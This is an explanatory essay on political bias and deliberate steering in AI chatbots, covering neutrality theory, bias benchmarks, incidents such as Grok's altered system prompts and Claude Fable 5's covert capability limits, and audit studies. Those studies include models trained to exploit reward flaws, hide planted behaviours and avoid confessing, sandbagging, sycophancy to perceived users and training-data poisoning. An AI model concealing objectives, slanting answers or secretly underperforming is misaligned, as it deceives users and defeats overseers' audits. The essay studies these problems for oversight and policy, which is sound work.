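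Nobody can sensibly certify a language model as fair in general, but a bank that uses one to grade loan applications can measure the 40 rates that matter to its customers.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political slant raises a different problem, because people disagree about what neutrality would be. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives three philosophical reasons for the claim in its title. Neutrality depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares. There is no neutral point between left and right, since a moderate view is also a political position. Finally, staying out of a dispute helps whichever side is stronger. The paper also gives technical reasons. Training text and raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer, because models choose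 their words partly at random.

How much this proves depends on which kind of neutrality is meant. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects. A state has neutral aims if it does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive view of life over another. Its effects are neutral only if its actions don't help any such view gain followers. Rawls thought neutral effects were impracticable. Joseph Raz, who was more concerned with how far someone helps or hinders each side, wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

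The argument about staying out of disputes is an objection only to the claim that a chatbot's effects can be neutral. A chatbot that refuses to discuss an election may help the incumbent even if its developer didn't want that. The other two arguments show that a developer who aims at neutrality has already accepted some values, but they don't show that the aim is incoherent. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede, when they discuss opposing views, that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance.

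Perfectly neutral effects on voters might not even be desirable. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, imagines developers training a chatbot until talking to it no longer changes how people intend to vote. If a user was about to change her mind for a good reason, the chatbot would have to hide the reason or argue against it.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They list eight ways to approximate it and the drawbacks of each.

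| Technique | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The model declines to answer. | The user gets no help, and refusing one side's questions more often is itself a bias. |
| **Avoidance** | The model states the current minimum wage and stops. | The user may be frustrated, and quoting the current figure can look like endorsing it. |
| **Reasonable pluralism** | The model presents every reasonable view. | Someone must decide which views are reasonable. Answers get long, and weak arguments may look as good as strong ones. |
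| **Output transparency** | The model says yes and labels its answer as left-leaning. | The answer may still influence people who read the label. |
| **Uniform neutrality** | Everyone gets the same answer, whatever their politics. | The model can't adapt to the user, and the shared answer may be slanted. |
| **Reflective neutrality** | The model agrees with the user. | Users' existing biases get stronger, and personalising models takes computing power. |
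| **System transparency** | The developer publishes the model's general leanings and their likely causes. | The bias remains and can affect even users who know about it. |
| **Neutrality through diversity** | Companies offer models with different leanings. | Users may be confused, some views may lack funding, and most current models lean the same way. |

A model can't satisfy all of these kinds of neutrality at once. If it gives everyone the same answer, it can't also agree with both a socialist and a libertarian. A law that required "neutrality" without saying which kind could therefore require opposite things.

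Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques now-outdated models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. A human check of a small sample found 75% agreement with its classifications.

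### When a balanced answer is wrong

Suppose official figures show that unemployment fell from 6% to 5% last year, and one party says that it fell while the other says that it rose. A chatbot that gives both claims equal weight favours neither party, but it leaves its users worse informed than if it had sided with the first.

David Rozado and Philip Tetlock therefore separate a model's preferences from its respect for evidence. They explain the idea in a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. *Viewpoint preference* (VP) is a tendency to describe some people, institutions or opinions more favourably than others, whether or not they deserve it. *Epistemic integrity* (EI) covers how well a model weighs evidence, recalls facts, forecasts events and represents views it doesn't favour. Ideological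 bias (IB) is the part of the preference that evidence doesn't excuse:

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

A model with a preference of 0.6 has a bias of 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9, and 0.48 if its integrity is 0.2. A model with no preference has a bias of zero even if it handles evidence terribly, like the chatbot that split the difference on unemployment. That is why Rozado and Tetlock report preference and integrity separately. A weakness of the formula is that a high average integrity score could hide a model's dogmatism about gun control if the model is excellent at mathematics and forecasting.

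To test integrity, the researchers give a model the same kind of evidence twice with the politics reversed. A 2026 update on the project gives results for thirty models. In some tests, the models judged things like a CV, a mathematical proof or a painting, and the researchers varied only the politics of the person behind it. The models slightly favoured left-wing people, and more capable models did so less. In other tests, the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked. The models favoured the left more strongly in these tests, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement.

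Rozado and Tetlock reduced the models' bias by asking for centrism, demanding rigour, allowing more reasoning or telling the models to ignore irrelevant political cues, but no method eliminated it. They have not yet given people the same tests, so they can't say whether the models are more biased than the humans who might replace them.

Training a model to favour true statements doesn't necessarily make it neutral either. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Reward models trained on everyday and scientific facts still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The slant was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Evidence favouring one side could explain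 the slant on climate, but this is less plausible for labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, so some of the slant probably had another cause.

### Why questionnaires mislead

Many claims that chatbots are left-wing come from questionnaires. A researcher asks a model to agree or disagree with a list of political statements, then uses the answers to place it on a left-right scale. The result depends partly on what the model has been told about who is asking.

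Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three such questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left when given no information about the asker. On 500 survey questions that sharply divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. That range fell to 14–43% when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

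Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models answer by default as if the asker leans left. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but a left-leaning model with no other clue might give its own favourite. Either way, a user who says nothing about herself still gets slanted answers. If she mentions her politics, the same model may tailor its answers to her views more than it favours one side, which amounts to reflective neutrality, though not necessarily by anyone's choice.

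An average score near the centre can also be misleading, because a model that answers at random will usually get one, and so will a model that is far left on half the questions and far right on the rest. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives the example of gemma-3-1b, a small Google model whose answers were, on one measure, about as consistent as guesses. Telling models to be centrist mostly made their answers milder. A model that switches from "strongly agree" to "agree" gets a more centrist score even though it still takes the same side.

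The language of the question also affects the political positions a model expresses. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested nine models on 24 political issues. Positions stayed stable across prompts in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%), and changing the language shifted them more than any other change the researchers tried. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) likewise concludes from Swiss election and referendum data that the measured bias depends on the test used.

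Even a reliable test of bias has to measure from some political centre. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish issues, in response to realistic requests for writing such as opinion pieces and social media posts. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except Grok, which deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. A position in the middle of Swedish politics could easily look left-wing to an American.

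### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
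- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models had reduced bias by about 30%. Most of the remaining bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so they would violate a law that required a score of zero on this test.

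OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on what counts as bias. OpenAI counts an unjustified political refusal as bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal as a way to approximate neutrality.

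Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how models respond to opposite requests, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay supporting Republican healthcare policy. A pair passes as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

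Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree and still miss the same problems, and these two sometimes disagreed in ways that mattered. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The choice of grader affected Llama 4's score the most. Anthropic also tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the results.

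In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models. If the test is the same, failures have fallen from five or six pairs in a hundred to one. But *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the pages the site checked didn't give the number of pairs or identify the grader. The site ran its own 36 pairs on Sonnet and Haiku, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model with a true rate of about 90% could still score 36 out of 36.

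Even-handedness in this sense also does not guarantee truth. A model could get full marks for writing two equally persuasive essays, one claiming that unemployment had risen and the other that it had fallen.

### Asking readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgements, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the slant people saw, particularly among Republicans.

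Some newer models still present both sides less often than Google's. When The Washington Post tested chatbots in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%, according to The Decoder. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more left-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

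The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides, though Gemini usually included both. The Post's results for Claude also don't contradict Anthropic's high scores, even after accounting for the different versions of Claude tested. In many of Anthropic's prompts, the user tells the model which side to argue for. A model may argue equally well for either side on request and still lean left when it has to choose what to include.

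### Maximum equal approval

Hall told the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. Stray designed his definition of neutrality for such questions. He would survey people on each side of an issue and, among the answers that both sides approve of equally, look for the one with the highest approval. The idea comes partly from Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their views.

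More formally, let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. The average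 scores were:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4, default** | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, default** | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, default** | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| **Llama Maverick, default** | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| **Grok 4.1, default** | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| **GPT-5.4, conservative** | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **GPT-5.4, liberal** | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| **GPT-5.4, balanced** | 0.68 | 0.69 |

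Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides' approval of them differed by only 0.01, but both sides liked the balanced answers better. The balanced answer was the most neutral by Stray's standard on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer was the most neutral on more than 15%.

Instructing GPT-5.4 to be balanced cut its average gap from 0.12 to 0.01. By this measure, a developer can remove nearly all of a model's average slant without retraining it. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 0.10 below its approval of answers that took its own side, a smaller drop than one might expect.

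Some topics were harder than these averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for a conservative one. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14 points lower for the balanced answer than for a liberal one. Some participants disapproved of including the other side at all. Approval was also lower when the question was angrily worded. A score of 0.68 is not very high, because 0.5 means that someone neither agrees nor disagrees that they approve, and 0.75 means that they agree.

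Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray hopes the method would also reward accuracy, because people would mark down an answer that left out their best evidence. But people who believe unemployment rose may mark down an answer for correctly stating that it fell.

Stray's standard also requires someone to decide which views count. He would exclude fringe views unless they become important to enough people, and he warns that an attacker could make a small group look larger by planting material in the training data. A regulator that adopted the standard would have to choose which opinions to include, which is much of what the free-speech groups fear.

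### Removing bias from inside the model

Instructions change what a model writes but leave its internal associations in place. Researchers can also look for the parts of the model that produce a bias and disable them, a method called pruning. Nyarko and colleagues tried this for racial bias in *Breaking Down Bias* (2025). They had more success disabling individual neurons, the model's smallest processing units, than attention heads, the larger components that relate words to one another.

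When they chose the neurons and tested the result in the same context, the average bias fell almost to zero. When they chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions, the average bias fell by only about 40%. For example, if the original model quoted black customers $500 more for a car, a 40% reduction would still leave a gap of $300.

This is some evidence for Resnik's balloon analogy, since a model's racial bias seems to be partly a collection of separate biases rather than a single fault that a developer can fix once. But the near-zero result also shows that a company can eliminate a specific, measurable bias, at least on average, if it knows where the model will be used, which the original developer usually doesn't. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that the law may need to make deployers liable, because a bank can test a model on its own loan decisions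 and a car dealer on its own prices.

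## Whether deliberate steering can be told from ordinary design and proved

Nobody can build an AI system without steering it. A bank that trains a racial bias out of its loan software has steered the software, and so has a vendor that trains one in. Critics of the FTC's proposal argue that a law against steering therefore makes no sense, but steering can be defined narrowly enough that the law wouldn't cover every developer, and some real cases meet these narrower definitions. Proving steering is harder than defining it, because a slanted answer looks the same whether or not anyone ordered the slant.

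### No model is unsteered

ZwillGen's lawyers write that an AI system is "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation likewise say that post-training has no purely factual stage where a developer could stop. The FTC can't sensibly order a company to return a model to its state before post-training, because the model was no use to anyone then.

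Even accuracy is a result of steering. ZwillGen points out that developers have to decide when a model should guess and when it should admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a model that always answers gets 80 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong. If its developer trained it to decline when unsure, it might answer only 70, getting 66 right and 4 wrong. That change would remove 16 wrong answers but also lose 14 right ones, and neither version is the natural setting. The number of hallucinations therefore depends partly on the developer's choice, although the FTC excuses them as a technical limitation.

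None of this excuses a dishonest developer. There is no natural way to service a car either, but a mechanic who bills for parts he never fitted has still cheated his customer. She can compare his work with what she asked for and what the garage promised. AI companies also make promises, which vary by company. The three groups note that xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic advertises Claude as safe. A refusal might therefore break xAI's promise but be consistent with Anthropic's.

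An earlier version of the same model can also serve as a baseline. If a company adds a sentence to a system prompt on Tuesday, anyone who saved Monday's answers can measure the sentence's effect, even if Monday's answers were also slanted. The objection still applies when there was no identifiable change, no definite request and no promise, as with ZwillGen's question about the most influential Americans.

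### Four tests

Four narrower tests could separate objectionable steering from ordinary design:

- **Intent.** Someone at the developer meant to move the outputs in that direction.
- **Concealment.** An ordinary user would not have learned of it before relying on the answer.
- **Conflict with the request.** The user got something other than what she asked for.
- **Benefit to the developer.** The developer or its owner gained something besides a better product.

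Each test is far too broad by itself. Developers intend a model to stop when it has answered the question, and they keep most of their engineering private. Every factual mistake conflicts with the user's request, and a company benefits from anything that attracts subscribers.

The first three tests combined are much narrower, and come close to what the FTC means by steering towards an undisclosed objective. Benefit works better as a clue to motive than as a requirement. The founder of the vegetarian shopping assistant might lose money by hiding the chicken, and his subscribers would be just as deceived. But a benefit makes an innocent explanation less likely. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, mention reports of mental-health chatbots whose prompts told them to promote drug sales, without telling users that this was advertising, which is not an instruction anyone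 writes by accident.

### How the tests apply to real cases

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, including black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the program to show "a range of people" because someone anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of football players. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google wanted and refused some harmless requests. Google intended the variety but, by its own account, not the pictures that caused the scandal. Whether this case meets the intent test therefore depends on whether the output is described as a range of people or as those particular pictures.

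xAI's Grok has provided three more cases. In February 2025, users noticed a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the reply of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Anyone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation while the line was there got an answer that left out evidence against xAI's owner. An employer is normally responsible for what its staff do in their jobs, so Babuschkin's explanation would probably be a weak defence to a charge of deception.

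That May, Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout 'White Genocide'*. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company blamed the same change when Grok later questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. In response, xAI published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, IT-Online reported.

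In July the objectionable instructions were at least partly public. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to PolitiFact, and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it. That weekend, xAI instructed Grok in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that another new instruction was to assume media viewpoints are biased. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks.

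xAI apologised and took Grok offline for a while. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports, the company blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the prompt and made Grok mirror the tone of posts on X. The tilt against the press was deliberate. There is no evidence that xAI wanted the antisemitism, though a company that tells a chatbot to be politically incorrect can hardly be astonished when some of the results are vile.

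An instructive case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the system card, a technical document published with the model. If someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing a training pipeline, Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by methods that included modifying the user's prompt. The user saw no sign that this had happened. A programmer who got a poor design couldn't tell whether Anthropic had limited the model or the model could do no better.

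*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic gave way. An update to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made the safeguards visible by 11 June. Ordinary users are very unlikely to see a system card. Whatever its reason, Anthropic could also benefit commercially from quietly giving rival AI developers worse help.

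Political censorship in Chinese models is also deliberate. The Cato Institute notes that the online version of DeepSeek's R1 restricts topics such as Tiananmen Square. Chinese regulations from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the policy is public, but a pupil who uses DeepSeek for her history homework may never have heard of it.

| Case | Intended? | Concealed? | Against the request? | Benefit to the developer? |
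|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini's pictures, February 2024** | The variety was, the historical errors weren't | Yes, until Google explained | Yes, for historical scenes | Wider appeal, outweighed by embarrassment |
| **Grok ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025** | Yes, by an employee | Unannounced, but users could read the prompt | Yes | Yes, to its owner's reputation |
| **Grok on "white genocide", May 2025** | Yes, by someone with access | Yes | Yes | None obvious |
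| **Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025** | Irreverence was, antisemitism apparently wasn't | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Claude Fable 5's weakened help, June 2026** | Yes | Stated in the system card but not in the chat | Yes | Possibly |
| **Censorship in Chinese models** | Yes | The law is public, but an answer may not mention it | Yes | Permission to operate in China |
| **An openly Catholic or Marxist chatbot** | Yes | No | No | Yes, from users who want one |
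| **An ordinary safety refusal** | Yes | No | Yes | Less legal risk and bad publicity |

How objectionable each case in this table is depends mostly on whether the steering is concealed. The Fable 5 limits and an ordinary safety refusal both deliberately frustrate the user, but the limits are hidden from her and the refusal is not. The Catholic chatbot may be the most slanted system in the table, but it is the least objectionable because its users chose the slant.

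The tests can be used without an unsteered model, but they require facts about what people at the company wanted. Most of what is known about the Google and Grok cases comes from the companies themselves.

### What an answer can reveal

Suppose that 10 AI companies out of 100 order their chatbots to lean left, and that 9 of the 10 succeed. The other 90 give no such order, but 54 of their chatbots lean left anyway because of their training text and raters. Only 9 of the 63 left-leaning chatbots then come from a company that ordered the slant, so a regulator who treated the slant as proof of intent would be wrong six times out of seven.

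Strange and specific outputs are better evidence of deliberate steering. A chatbot is very unlikely to bring up South African politics in reply to unrelated questions unless someone has interfered with it, and xAI confirmed the interference the day after it began. But no one could tell from the replies alone who had interfered or why.

Even a very specific pattern in a model's outputs can wrongly suggest deliberate steering. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. This looked like xAI's owner imposing his views. But Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a different explanation from xAI. According to the company, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for the company's or Musk's views. xAI also said that when users asked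 for Grok's surname, its internet search picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". If this account is true, nobody ordered either behaviour, though only xAI's records could confirm that.

Software doesn't solve the problem. Srivastav and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise manipulative answers in ten categories, including commercial and political manipulation. They planted blatant examples in half of the test cases. When they told GPT-4.1 which category to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without that help, the newer GPT-5.4 missed 27% and also wrongly flagged 10%. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all but flagged two-thirds of the clean answers.

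If manipulation is rare, these error rates make most flags false. Suppose an auditor uses GPT-5.4 to screen 10,000 answers, 100 of them manipulative. It would catch 73 and wrongly flag 990 others, so 93% of the flagged answers would not be manipulative. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the European Union's, prohibit more than anyone can currently detect. They also found no clear standard for a manipulation-free answer in real-world use, where persuasion, personalisation and manipulation overlap. Even a correctly flagged answer doesn't prove intent, because training on raters' preferences can make a model flattering or overly persuasive without anyone intending it.

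But an auditor can compare many answers instead of judging them one at a time. Suppose she gives the shopping assistant the same 200 price lists before and after an update. The old version recommends meat for 150 of them and the new version for none. Luck can't explain that difference, so the update must have caused it. A fault in how the assistant reads the meat section would have the same effect, but she can check for one by asking for the price of the chicken. If the assistant gives the right price and still never recommends it, a reading fault becomes much less likely. She needs the old version to make the before-and-after comparison, and companies regularly retire their models.

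### Prompts, documents and witnesses

A system prompt is much stronger evidence because it can state the aim in words. Nobody needed statistics to see the aim of the February instruction to Grok. However, a chatbot pressed to reveal its prompt may make one up. In the February case, Babuschkin confirmed that the prompt users had found was real. A prompt also won't show steering that the developer did in training.

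To prove steering in training, an investigator needs the company's internal documents, such as the instructions given to raters, the fine-tuning examples and the pre-release test results. In the shopping assistant's case, the best evidence would be a message from the founder telling the engineers to take meat out of the comparisons. A test report showing that the assistant never recommended chicken would be weaker, because it would prove only that the company knew about the omission.

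Witnesses can supply what the documents leave out. Raghavan admitted that Google had tuned Gemini to show varied people, but denied that it wanted the historical errors. Babuschkin admitted that the instruction existed, but denied that Musk was involved. The admissions are good evidence, since neither company had much to gain from making them up. The denials may well be true, but neither man made them under oath. In its public explanations, xAI didn't name the employee it blamed in February or the one it blamed in May. Sworn testimony from those two people would be better evidence than any number of Grok's answers.

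### Audits for hidden aims

Researchers have tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim without the company admitting it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model prompts and read the replies.

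In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, using four training recipes for each, which made 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, similar to the shopping assistant's, was withholding information from users who might harm animals. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

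The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary conversation** | 35.5% |
| **Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated auditing program** | 30.9% |
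| **Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen** | 51.6% |
| **Conversation, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place** | 53.2% |
| **Conversation, plus many raw texts that the model had to continue** | 58.0% |

The three best methods work without access to the inside of the model, but they require more control than a chatbot's website offers, and a company can refuse to provide it. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than these three. Results also varied widely around the averages. With ordinary conversation, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts, but in one set of models it found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Better tools raised that to as many as 15.

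The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. It succeeded in 51.3% of attempts across all the tools when they trained models on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker method of teaching them not to confess. It succeeded in only 22.2% when they trained models on demonstrations of the behaviour and directly penalised confessions, and a developer with something to hide could do the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted so narrowly may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. However, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better.

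These audits are more useful for producing leads than proof. An investigator who gets one of ten accusations right has made nine false ones. Models can also report faults they don't have. They often did so when Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes another method, training a model to report its own objectives. The investigator doesn't need the original training data or access to the model's internal activity. But she has to train the model further, so the company would normally have to cooperate.

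A case like Fable 5's might be the hardest to detect from outside. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others in which sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The public learned about the Fable 5 limits because Anthropic described them in the system card.

### The bias that somebody else chose

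An audit that found a preference for Russia wouldn't prove that anyone at the company had put it there, because the preference might come from Russian articles in the training text. As FDD complains, the FTC's proposal overlooks this source of distortion because it concerns only what AI companies do to their own models. Governments can try to shape the material that models learn from, which researchers call "model grooming". This gives them a way to influence a chatbot's users without persuading them directly or going through the company.

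FDD cites a study in which researchers poisoned a dataset that AI systems were using. The systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and noticed the manipulation in only 6%. FDD also cites research in *Nature* on how state control of the media affects language models. The models describe countries with little press freedom more favourably, presumably because those countries publish less criticism of themselves.

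Model grooming meets all four tests if one applies them to the foreign government. That government intends the slant, conceals it and benefits from it, and the user gets something she didn't ask for. A rule about developers' intentions doesn't cover model grooming, because the developers don't intend the slant.

FDD wants the FTC to treat the lack of a warning as a potentially deceptive omission. It compares the problem to paid endorsements, where the FTC already requires endorsers to disclose a hidden connection to the seller. The comparison is imperfect, because a paid endorser knows about the payment. A warning would at least not require the company to decide whether the foreign source was right. It could work when a chatbot searches the web, since the company can see which sites the answer relied on. It is much less practical for training text, because a model blends millions of documents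 and nobody can reliably trace an ordinary answer to a few of them. Someone would also have to decide which governments count as adversaries, and FDD's own list of countries that try to influence models includes Turkey, a NATO ally.

### The reward for not looking

A rule that punishes only deliberate steering gives companies a reason not to test for bias. Suppose two chatbots have the same unintended political slant. One company tests for it, discusses the results by email and decides that a fix would cost too much. The other never tests. A prosecutor could use the emails to argue that the first company chose to keep the slant, but would have no such evidence against the second.

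Correcting the slant could also be risky, because the company would have to change the model's answers on purpose, and a critic could call that steering in the other direction. The careless company never has to make that decision. The FTC would also excuse errors caused by technical limits, and a company that doesn't test can more easily blame those limits for whatever its model does.

The doctrine of wilful blindness gives courts a partial remedy. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That might apply to an executive who cancelled a test because she feared the result, but it wouldn't apply to one who never thought of testing.

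ZwillGen's alternative deals with the problem more directly. It would have the FTC ask whether a company has evidence for its claims about its product, as the agency does with other advertisers. The records FDD wants companies to keep would be one kind of evidence. The company that never tested its chatbot would be in breach if it had advertised the chatbot as even-handed, whatever it had intended. A company would have no duty to test if it didn't claim that its chatbot was fair.

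## How much harm unintended bias and deliberate steering do

An intent rule rewards companies for not checking for unintended bias. How much that matters depends on how much harm the undetected bias does. Researchers look for unintended bias by asking models to judge fictional people, and they measure the effect of a slant by having slanted chatbots talk to real people.

### Changing only the name

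In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with typically white names 50% more often than otherwise identical applicants with typically black names. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the same method to advice from language models. In one of their 42 prompts, a user asks how much to offer first for a bicycle from a named seller. The researchers ran every prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, producing 168,000 answers from GPT-4. The model suggested much lower offers for bicycles and cars when the seller had a typically black name. Across the study, names typical of black women got the worst results. The only consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favoured black players.

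The gap was often easy to reduce. It nearly vanished when the prompt included a number to start from, such as the car's estimated value. Adding a description without a number worked less reliably. For house purchases, it created a racial gap where there had been none, and GPT-4's responses sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

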